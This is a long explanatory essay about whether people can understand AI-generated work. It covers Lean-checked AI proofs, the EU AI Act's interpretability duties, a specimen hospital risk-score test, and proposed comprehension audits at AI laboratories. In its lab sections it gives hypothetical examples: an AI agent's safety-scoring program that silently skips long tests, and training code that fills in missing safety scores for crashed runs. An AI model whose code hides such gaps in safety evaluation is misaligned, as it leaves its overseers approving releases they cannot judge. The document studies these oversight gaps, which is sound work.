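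People could check the meaning of the formal statement much sooner. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counted 327,902 lines of Lean code in the release. The auditors read the main statement within a day and found that it matched the standard conjecture, but they had not yet inspected every definition used along the way. Those intermediate definitions matter to anyone who wants to learn from the proof, but a badly chosen one could not make the final theorem false, because the kernel has checked that the argument proves the stated result. Only the definitions used in the statement can change its meaning, so an auditor can leave most of the code unread.

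Even a short statement can take expertise to judge. This one does not require the space to be compact, which roughly means limited in extent and with no missing points. That requirement would be redundant, because the statement already requires the space to have the same overall shape as the sphere, in a sense called homotopy equivalence, and no non-compact four-dimensional space does. A topologist would know this, but a programmer carefully reviewing the code might not, and might suspect that some unbounded space is a trivial counterexample.

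### Reliance without understanding

Aaronson's attitude to the proof of his conjecture can apply to all certified results. If a machine has checked every step and people have checked the statement, anyone can rely on the theorem, whether or not they understand the proof. Waiting until people understand a proof could take a long time. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs.

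Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, argued that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of it. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof used a massive computer calculation and caused much controversy. Thurston thought the critics had little doubt that the theorem was true but still wanted to understand why. He compared this to people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that a list of answers was not what they wanted.

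Thurston was also defending his own work, which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used as an example when they criticized speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget this context, and that Thurston never fully published the proof in question. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling of results and the need for a written proof. Thurston's colleagues had his insight without a complete proof. Readers of the exotic-sphere result have a complete proof, and checking it in Lean addresses Jaffe and Quinn's concern about reliability, but these readers do not yet have the understanding that concerned Thurston.

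Thurston observed that a mathematician can often explain a new proof to a colleague in the same subfield within minutes, using gestures, pictures and questions. An AI-written proof may have no human author who can do this. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI's release included a proof, but she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to state two key properties of the construction, and it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. At least that part of the paper, then, could have been written more readably.

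### When a certificate is enough

Whether a lack of understanding is an oversight failure depends on the decision being made. Suppose a committee has promised a prize to whoever settles the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Once a topologist has confirmed that the Lean statement is the right one, understanding the proof would not change the committee's decision. This case therefore doesn't meet the working test, which requires the unread part of an output to hold information that should have changed the decision. The same is true of a mathematician who uses the theorem as one step in another proof.

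A statement can be written correctly and still be the wrong one to base a decision on. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain groups can be identified from algebras built out of them. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives another counterexample and explains that mathematicians had come to regard the original conjecture as too broad and had separated out a narrower version about groups called higher-rank lattices. A funder who knew only that "Connes' conjecture is false" might stop funding work on the narrower version, which the disproof does not settle.

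Misreading a theorem can also lead to bad policy. Aaronson recounts that after PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. It would be a serious mistake for a bank's head of security to cancel a plan to replace the bank's encryption, believing this meant quantum computers would never break it. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about random inputs, while Shor's algorithm, the quantum method that threatens widely used encryption, exploits a repeating pattern.

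If the security chief had received only the theorem and its certificate, this would be an oversight failure. She had the authority and time to decide correctly, but few people in her job could work out the theorem's limits from the Lean code. PSI's announcement explains in one sentence that the exponential saving is impossible unless the input has a rare pattern. That sentence would have been enough, even if she understood none of the proof.

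Verified software raises the same problem. Suppose the water company's AI system writes a program to control a tank that overflows at 4 metres, along with a Lean proof that the level never exceeds 4 metres. The program signals the inlet valve to close when the water reaches 3.95 metres. In the formal model, the valve closes instantly. The real valve stays open for another ten seconds while the water rises one centimetre a second, so the tank overflows five seconds after the signal, even though the theorem about the model is true.

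The duty engineer knows how slowly the inlet valve closes, so she would see the problem immediately if the system displayed "This proof assumes that the inlet valve closes instantly". If the assumption appears only in code that competent engineers do not read correctly, the proof meets the working test for an oversight failure.

The company might later want to adapt the program to a larger tank. An engineer who understood the proof could predict which changes would invalidate it. Without that understanding, she could have the AI system write a new proof and then check it in Lean. Similarly, PSI's system improved its own theorem twice, and Lean accepted the final version. She would still have to check that the new model described the new tank.

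## The EU AI Act's duty to make outputs interpretable

The tank controller's developer could easily have added a sentence about the inlet valve. For some AI systems, EU law will soon require developers to supply information that people need to interpret outputs. The EU AI Act is the bloc's main law on AI, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists safety laws for products such as medical devices, machinery and toys. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. If a hospital buys a risk score from a software company, the hospital is the deployer and the company is the provider.

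### What Articles 13, 14 and 15 require

The European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 14* pages give the text as amended to 27 July 2026. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. These must describe any technical features that make the output easier to interpret and, where applicable, explain how to interpret it.

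Article 14 concerns the individual people whom a deployer assigns to oversee the system. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interpret the system's output correctly, understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The difference between the two articles matters in a hospital where the data team interprets a risk score correctly, so the organisation can interpret the output, but the night nurse who oversees the system misreads it.

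Accuracy is a separate duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The table compares it with the duty on interpretation.

| | Accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must achieve | An "appropriate level" throughout the system's life | Deployers and overseers who are able to interpret the output |
| Results the provider must publish | Accuracy levels and the metrics behind them | None |
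| Measurement methods | The Commission must encourage benchmarks | No equivalent |
| Minimum score | None | None |

The Act therefore requires both accuracy and interpretability but sets no minimum level for either, and it requires providers to measure and publish only accuracy. A buyer can use the instructions for two risk scores to compare their accuracy, but has no figures for how often nurses misread the scores.

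Without a measure, what counts as compliance is also unclear. Suppose the manual for the water company's pump monitor explains on page 30 that the failure risk is a daily figure. The provider could argue that it had enabled engineers to interpret 0.05 correctly because the manual explained it. A regulator could reply that most engineers still misread the screen, and that Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee "effectively". The second reading fits the article's purpose better, since an unread explanation reduces no risk, but the word "enabled" also allows the first. The European Commission accepts in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

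### Later dates and unfinished standards

The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties now start on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page gives both dates for the duty to make outputs interpretable. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, Annex I products include medical devices, so the duties will not apply to a high-risk hospital score that falls under medical device law until August 2028.

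Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that in 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, and that they missed both that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286, which covers quality management.

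The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published it as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents lists clauses on how quickly overseers must react, on overload and on testing for automation bias. Under the interpretation of outputs, it lists only support for overseers and their training material. The full text may still include a comprehension test, but automation bias is the only human factor with a clause named for testing it. Part 2, a draft listed in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers transparency.

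Official guidance does not yet fill the gap. The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidance covers only which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission plans further guidelines on how to meet the requirements. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has issued a guideline on Article 14 for use until harmonised standards are ready. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) is draft international guidance on human oversight.

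If a measure of interpretation becomes part of EU practice, it will probably come from a standards committee, so outsiders need to see what these committees are doing. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed.

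### Checklists or tests with people

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an auditor could check compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist, which the auditor might use to confirm that overseers have been told about over-reliance and adequately trained, and that the system has a stop button. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and override the decisions they should. Researchers could also compare several designs in an experiment and choose the one that works best.

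A checklist is quick and cheap, but it can certify oversight that does not work. The water company would pass all three checks above if it had trained the engineer, warned her about over-reliance and given her a stop button, but she would still read 0.05 as a monthly risk. A longer list would not necessarily help because, as Langer and colleagues point out, auditors could keep adding items indefinitely, such as particular skills or maximum shift lengths.

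Empirical tests can find the misreading, but they are expensive and need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether the tests should be repeated after a new software version or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

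That trigger would miss the pump display, because its checklist result would be clear but wrong. It would be safer to base the decision on the harm a misreading could cause. If that harm could be serious, the provider should have to test the output with real readers, whatever the checklist shows. A checklist could be enough for a tool that sorts maintenance invoices.

Langer and colleagues also warn that some requirements are hard to test because nobody agrees on the right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Correct interpretation is often easier to test, because the provider knows what the output is supposed to mean. A standards body could therefore begin with interpretation and leave the harder requirements until later. But until there are concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could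 defend whatever it had done as the best available option.

### A head scan as an example

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework by Gaube and colleagues, includes a template for documenting who oversees a system, what they monitor and how they can intervene. They tried it on four uses, including an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspicious areas, gives a probability of bleeding and can move urgent scans up the radiologist's list. The radiologist checks individual results, senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns over weeks or months, and compliance officers and regulators enforce the rules.

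Filling in the template shows how radiologists could misread the tool. Poorly calibrated probabilities can make them trust it too much or too little. Movement during the scan or earlier surgery can make it less reliable. Radiologists who depend on its sorting may also feel falsely reassured when it misses a bleed. A technical fault may keep some scans from reaching the AI server, so an unflagged scan could mean either that the tool found no bleeding or that it never analyzed the scan. A provider could test whether radiologists understand this by showing them an unflagged scan and asking what they can conclude from it.

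The template does not show whether radiologists would answer correctly. In the completed example, overseers interpret the tool's signals by combining expert pattern recognition with the images, the patient's history and the tool's known weaknesses. A department could write this plausible description of good practice without checking whether anyone follows it. The template is most useful for preparing a test, because it identifies the readers, their workload and the mistakes to look for. Gaube and colleagues regard testing for compliance as an open problem.

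### The American approach: reviewing the basis

US law, by contrast, excludes software that supports clinicians' decisions from medical device regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The agency advises developers to describe in plain language the software's purpose, the patient data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and the evidence behind it.

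A provider breaches a duty under the EU AI Act if people cannot interpret the outputs of its high-risk system. In the US, software that clinicians cannot independently review loses an exemption from device regulation, but it may still reach the market as a regulated device. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so the head CT tool would be a regulated device even if its outputs were clearly explained.

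The two laws also concern different kinds of understanding. The EU Act requires that users can interpret an output. A doctor who correctly reads "12% chance of needing intensive care within 24 hours" has interpreted the output, but cannot judge whether to believe the figure without knowing where it came from. The US criterion concerns whether users can review the basis for an output. A doctor could review all the blood results behind the 12% and still endanger a patient by taking it to be the risk for the whole hospital stay. A hospital needs both kinds of understanding, and neither law specifies what share of readers must have them.

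The FDA's guidance is more explicit than the EU Act about time pressure. The agency considers software for time-critical decisions poorly suited to the exemption, because a clinician in an emergency may have no time to review anything independently.

### A specimen requirement for a hospital risk score

The table shows how a rule could turn "correctly interpret" into something an auditor can check. It is an illustration for this reference, and no regulator has adopted or proposed it. It assumes a score that gives the chance a patient on an ordinary ward will need intensive care within 24 hours.

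| Element | Specimen wording (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Readers | The provider shall test 100 ward nurses and junior doctors, chosen at random from the rotas of at least five hospitals that took no part in the design. At least 30 shall have less than a year's experience. |
| Working time | Readers shall use the real screen in a simulated shift, with ordinary interruptions and at most 60 seconds per patient. |
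| Cases | An independent body shall write the cases and questions. Some cases shall have missing data, and in some the score shall be wrong. |
| Correct interpretations | At least 90 of the 100 readers shall answer each critical question correctly. |
| Dangerous misreadings | On each critical question, no more than 2 readers shall give an answer that would delay urgent care. |
| Retesting | The provider shall repeat the test after any update that changes the display, the meaning of the score or its accuracy, and at least every two years. |
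| Publication | The instructions for use shall give the results next to the accuracy figures. |

Critical questions would cover the period the score refers to, what a blank score means and which of two patients to see first. A nurse who mistakes a 12% daily risk for the risk over a five-day stay would be making a dangerous misreading, because a steady 12% daily risk amounts to about 47% over the stay. The separate limit on dangerous misreadings follows the practice in tests of safety symbols.

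The pass marks are less strict than they look. If exactly 90 of 100 readers answer correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident only that at least about 84% of all such readers would. Two dangerous misreadings in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. To rule out a rate above 3%, a regulator would need either 100 readers with no dangerous misreadings or a larger sample. It should set these limits according to how much harm a misreading could do and how likely a colleague would be to catch it.

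The 60 seconds is also a placeholder, and the provider should replace it with the time staff actually have. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and more insight into how the AI reached its marks. A test that allowed five minutes per answer would have revealed little about how well they could check the marks at the pace required.

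The provider cannot foresee the conditions in every ward, so each hospital would also need to run a short check with its own staff before switching the score on. Article 14 allows this division of work, since it covers both measures the provider builds in and measures the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out.

### Whether the rule would legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require, so the policies provide false reassurance. A government can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, even if that official cannot catch its mistakes, and can blame the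 official when something goes wrong.

An earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), shows why he doubts human review. Online participants read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some also saw a statistical risk score. Seeing the score made participants' predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. Participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. They also responded to the score in ways that raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. Gaube and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

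The participants were not judges, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. Trained judges deciding real cases might do better, although they would have less time and more pressure. The comparison with the score measures only predictive accuracy, while a judge must also decide how much risk justifies detaining someone who has not been convicted. Even so, the findings show a weakness in any rule that tests only comprehension, because a participant could know what a 40% risk meant and still be unable to tell when the figure was wrong.

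The specimen requirement has the same weakness if an auditor reports only the share of correct interpretations. A hospital could advertise a pass as proof of effective oversight when the test showed only that nurses could interpret the scores correctly. The auditor should report separately how often readers noticed wrong scores and how often they overruled correct ones. If their reviews did not reduce harm compared with using the score automatically, the provider should not be allowed to count human review as a safeguard. It would have to make the system safe another way or not sell it for that use.

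Because of these unequal responses, the test should also include pairs of patients with the same score and clinical details who differ only in race, sex or age, and the auditor should compare how readers interpret the score for each. Overall pass marks could hide a consistent difference between groups. Article 13 already requires providers, when appropriate, to describe how a system performs for specific groups, but a score that is equally accurate for two groups can still lead to unequal treatment if readers respond to it differently.

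With these additions, the rule comes close to part of Green's remedy. He proposes that a public body should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. He also proposes letting the public review the justification and evidence before the body adopts the algorithm. A test with real readers can provide the evidence about oversight, but it cannot settle whether a court should use risk scores to decide who stays in jail. Passing the test should therefore not be treated as permission to use the scores.

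### Cost and designing to the test

A test with 100 clinicians is expensive compared with a checklist. If each spent two hours on it at €50 an hour, their time would cost €10,000, and writing the cases and building the simulation could easily cost several times as much. A company with 200 hospital customers could spread this cost far more widely than a start-up with two. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without compliance departments may hesitate to use AI because they cannot tell what the law requires.

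Part of that worry is about uncertainty, which a published test would reduce. A small company would know what it had to show, and a standards body could supply ready-made cases for common kinds of score. The Act also allows oversight measures to vary with risk, so a regulator could require the full test only where misreading an output could cause serious injury, and accept 20 readers elsewhere. Frequent updates are harder to accommodate, because a provider that changes its model every month cannot recruit 100 clinicians each time. It would have to keep the display and the meaning of the score fixed between full tests, and use a small panel to check that readers still understood the score. Some providers would therefore update less often, which could delay improvements in accuracy.

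The other objection is that providers would design for the test and neglect everything else. Getting them to design for the test is partly the purpose of the rule. If a company puts "within 24 hours" in large type because the auditor will ask about the time period, nurses benefit on every shift. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for providers to neglect what the test leaves out, and drawing readers at random from rotas stops them from picking unusually able ones.

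Neither precaution would reveal that a score had become confusing in use, for example because a hospital had added three other alerts to the same screen. Hospitals could check by occasionally asking a nurse, during a quiet moment in a real shift, what the score in front of her means. If the share of correct answers fell well below the published figure, the provider would have to investigate and, if the display was at fault, repeat the test. These checks would also discourage providers from designing displays only to pass the test, because such displays would soon produce bad results on the wards.

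## Testing whether staff at AI laboratories understand AI-written work

Staff at the companies that build the most advanced AI models have far more AI-written code to understand than the engineer adapting the tank controller, who had one program, because AI now writes most of those companies' code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Reviewers still have to read the additional code, whether or not it is useful.

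*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. A person can do all of that without understanding the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts understanding the research process, alongside informed control, as part of overseeing it. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

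### Clear code that nobody has time to read

Suppose an engineer in 2024 merged 100 lines a day and a colleague spent an hour reading them. At eight times the volume, reading with the same care would take the colleague a full working day, even if every line were legible. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up with Claude. An automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

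Developers elsewhere also often run AI-written code without reading all of it carefully. In a survey of 116 people, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. The share was about half among those with at least eight years' experience and no more than 13% among those with less. Respondents who read the code carefully less often reported accepting code that later turned out to have a bug. In another survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), developers said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they used AI.

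*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone who understands nothing about an output can still approve or reject it. Requiring a person to approve each change therefore doesn't ensure that anyone understands the changes.

Under the working test, merging a correct and harmless change is the right decision even if nobody has read it, so unread code is not always an oversight failure. It becomes dangerous because a later decision may depend on something in the code. Suppose an AI agent writes a program that scores models for safety. The program skips any test lasting more than ten minutes, and the agent notes this clearly in a comment on line 4,000. A manager sees a good score and approves a release, unaware that the longest tests never ran. That fact should have changed her decision, and she could have learned it from a sentence beside the score.

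### Learning less with AI help

Reviewers also need enough skill to notice when something is wrong, and they build much of that skill by doing the work themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when AI does part of that work. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

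The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, averaging 50% compared with 67% for the group without it (InfoQ, 2026). The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all the code and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, took two and a half minutes longer and averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more eager to learn.

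The experiment measured how well people learned something new, not whether experts lose skills they already have. It still matters for AI laboratories, because someone who never learns a new method cannot check AI work that uses it. On the loss of existing skills, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sustained AI use made people less vigilant and less able to recognize abnormalities. They connect it to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the system fails.

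### A minimum level of comprehension

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, argue that an overseer must be able to find faults in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and call for help. Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another. They call the lowest acceptable level of these abilities the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, and suggest periodically testing whether overseers meet it without AI help. For example, a software engineer might have to diagnose a bug that an examiner had inserted, or trace the cause of a past incident.

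Lin and colleagues propose that if overseers fall below the threshold, the organisation should redesign the work, add a second reviewer or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. They also argue that more accurate AI does not remove the problem, because people have fewer chances to discover how much they have forgotten when failures are rare.

Lin and colleagues give no numerical pass mark. They argue that oversight would collapse suddenly below the threshold, but they do not measure this. Whether they are right affects how often to test. If understanding fades gradually, yearly checks would show the decline in time, but a sudden collapse could happen between two checks.

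### An oral examination before release

Bodkin and colleagues want to make understanding a condition for continuing development. They know of no published safety regime for leading AI developers that does this. The EU AI Act requires outputs to be interpretable, but this requirement covers the use of high-risk systems, not the research behind new models.

Under the proposal, auditors, preferably outsiders, work inside the company for months with access to its code and experiments. They select a "contribution", a meaningful piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment or a new way of training a model. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes by hundreds of agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

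The auditors may choose a contribution because it is important or new, because the records suggest little human review, or at random. They prepare without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice. The contributors spend up to about ninety minutes explaining what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. The depth required depends on the subject. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers.

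| Required understanding | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves and the process that produced it |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The limited tier exists because nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do. Under it, contributors only need to understand as much as the industry generally does.

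A contribution passes if, for each important aspect, at least one person present can answer questions adequately. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if there is a gap in the team's understanding that is in a less critical part or arose because someone left. It fails if there is a serious gap in an important part. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. Individuals face no disciplinary action, so they have less reason to bluff.

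Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented case, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically promotes the model with the best combined score. The auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early. The team lead replies that the program excludes it, but the code fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs. If three completed runs scored 60, 70 and 80 for safety, a run that crashed before the safety test would get 70 and could outrank the one that scored 60. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. The contribution fails, although the team explained the design well and people had reviewed every code change.

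In their other invented case, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer cannot justify leaving out the first but can explain what happened and what remains unknown, so the work passes with recommendations. A pass therefore shows that people understand their work, even if the work is flawed. A company that advertised a pass as proof of sound research would be misusing it.

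### What happened to human review in public projects

Bodkin and colleagues also examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use, and the amount of code regular contributors submitted had risen by a median of 183%.

Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, much as in 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each repository based on its number of contributors. Among 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, with or without AI, humans reviewed less than 30% of the changes.

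Comments per line of code fell more clearly. Reviewers left about four comments per 1,000 lines in early 2024. By June 2026, they left about 1.4 on changes with detected AI use and 1.8 on the rest. Code per contributor had nearly tripled, so reviewers were probably writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over far more code. This inference is rough because the two figures cover different groups.

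Fewer comments per line do not prove that reviewers understood less, because the line counts include automatically generated files, which people rarely discuss, and a good change may need no comment. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a reason for auditors to look more closely, and acknowledge that work inside AI laboratories may differ.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors cannot examine everything, so they have to sample. Suppose a fraction f of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f. If failures are independent, n contributions all pass with probability (1 − f)^n, which gives:

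chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25%, the chance of finding at least one failure in sixteen audits is 1 − 0.75^16, just under 99%, so it takes seventeen audits to reach 99%. The table from Bodkin and colleagues shows the number of audits needed in other cases.

| Contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
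| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number for a large company, but they would show only that a problem exists. If the company makes 1,000 contributions a quarter, any particular one has a 98.3% chance of not being audited. Random audits are therefore suited to their main purpose in the proposal, detecting a general loss of understanding. To catch a particular dangerous contribution, auditors have to select contributions by risk.

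Even if all seventeen contributions pass, the auditors can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of all contributions would fail.

The formula also assumes that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If half the teams that should fail an audit pass it, a true failure rate of 25% appears to be 12.5%, and auditors need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of detection. Failures may also cluster in one overstretched team, so auditors should spread the sample across teams.

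### Testing the people who approve deployment

Engineers who understand their work may still pass it to an executive who does not. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for people who decide whether to deploy a system. They often rely on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now produce a coherent one that nobody understands.

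The method asks decision makers to show that they understand the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision's consequences, and why they are considering this decision rather than an alternative. For each of these, they should be able to do five things:

- **Explain** it in their own words.
- **Reason** from the evidence to the main conclusions.
- **Predict** what would follow if something changed.
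- **Challenge** it by finding weaknesses.
- **Revise** it, by saying what would have to change to support the decision.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests for an imaginary robotics company that is considering using an AI agent to write its product code. In one, an expert changes a fact, for example by halving the capacity of the human reviewers, and the decision maker predicts which safety claims would weaken. In another, the expert plants an error in the safety case and asks the decision maker to find it. In a similar test, an analysis of the system contains two or three errors, and the decision maker, who isn't told how many, must find them all to pass.

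A test that asks staff to find errors planted in a document has known answers, whereas the grade in an oral examination depends on the auditor's judgement. It is also hard to pass by reciting a summary. But people who know that a document contains errors will search harder than usual, so their results probably overstate how well they would do in ordinary work.

The decision maker also lists what she does not understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item. She can ignore the model's internal design if her decision depends only on its test results. If she cannot tell whether the human reviewers catch as many errors as the safety case claims, she must find out, have good grounds to rely on someone who knows, or decline to decide.

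Barrett and colleagues designed the tests but have not tried them on decision makers, and they left the test for revising the safety argument blank. In their twelve-week trial, four team members played experts and decision makers. Writing down what they understood made them notice gaps in their knowledge of a case they had helped to build. This is encouraging, but the trial did not include executives under pressure to approve a release.

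### Delay and rehearsed answers

Comprehension audits could delay releases considerably. If auditors examine five of the contributions behind a release, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing, the release has a 41% chance of being paused. A company racing its competitors would have a strong reason to press for fewer audits or more lenient grading. A pause could also hold back an urgent security fix, so the rules would need an exception that allows the fix to be released first and requires the audit soon afterwards.

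The audits themselves would be much less of a burden than long pauses. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of training auditors and giving them access. No laboratory has yet run such a pilot. Because it would not stop any releases, it could measure the burden of the audits but not that of the delays.

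Contributors might also study the work just before the meeting. It would help the company to have people who understand the work, but studying it late would hide that they had approved it without understanding it. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make this preparation harder. Auditors can also look for notes and decisions from the time of approval, which would help them distinguish someone who never understood the work from someone who has forgotten the details.

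A ban on AI help also needs enforcement. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. This should be less of a problem in an in-person audit where auditors watch the screens.

### Auditors who also rely on AI

Auditors have as much code to review as everyone else, and Bodkin and colleagues allow them to use AI to prepare. But if an AI summary omits the rule for runs that stop early, the auditor may never ask about it. The proposal requires auditors to justify their grades from their own understanding, and a review board watches for signs that they depend too much on AI.

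In the pilot, two auditors would grade separately and should agree on at least 90% of their ratings. That target is too easy to meet if nearly everyone passes. Two auditors who each passed 95% of subjects at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). It would be more informative to give auditors some practice cases with known gaps in a team's understanding and count how many of those gaps they find.

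Bodkin and colleagues argue that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself, although some developers may prefer to let AI do all the reviewing. AI reviewers can find bugs that people miss, but a company that relies on them alone will not know whether its staff could take over when the reviewers are wrong.

### Understanding spread across a team

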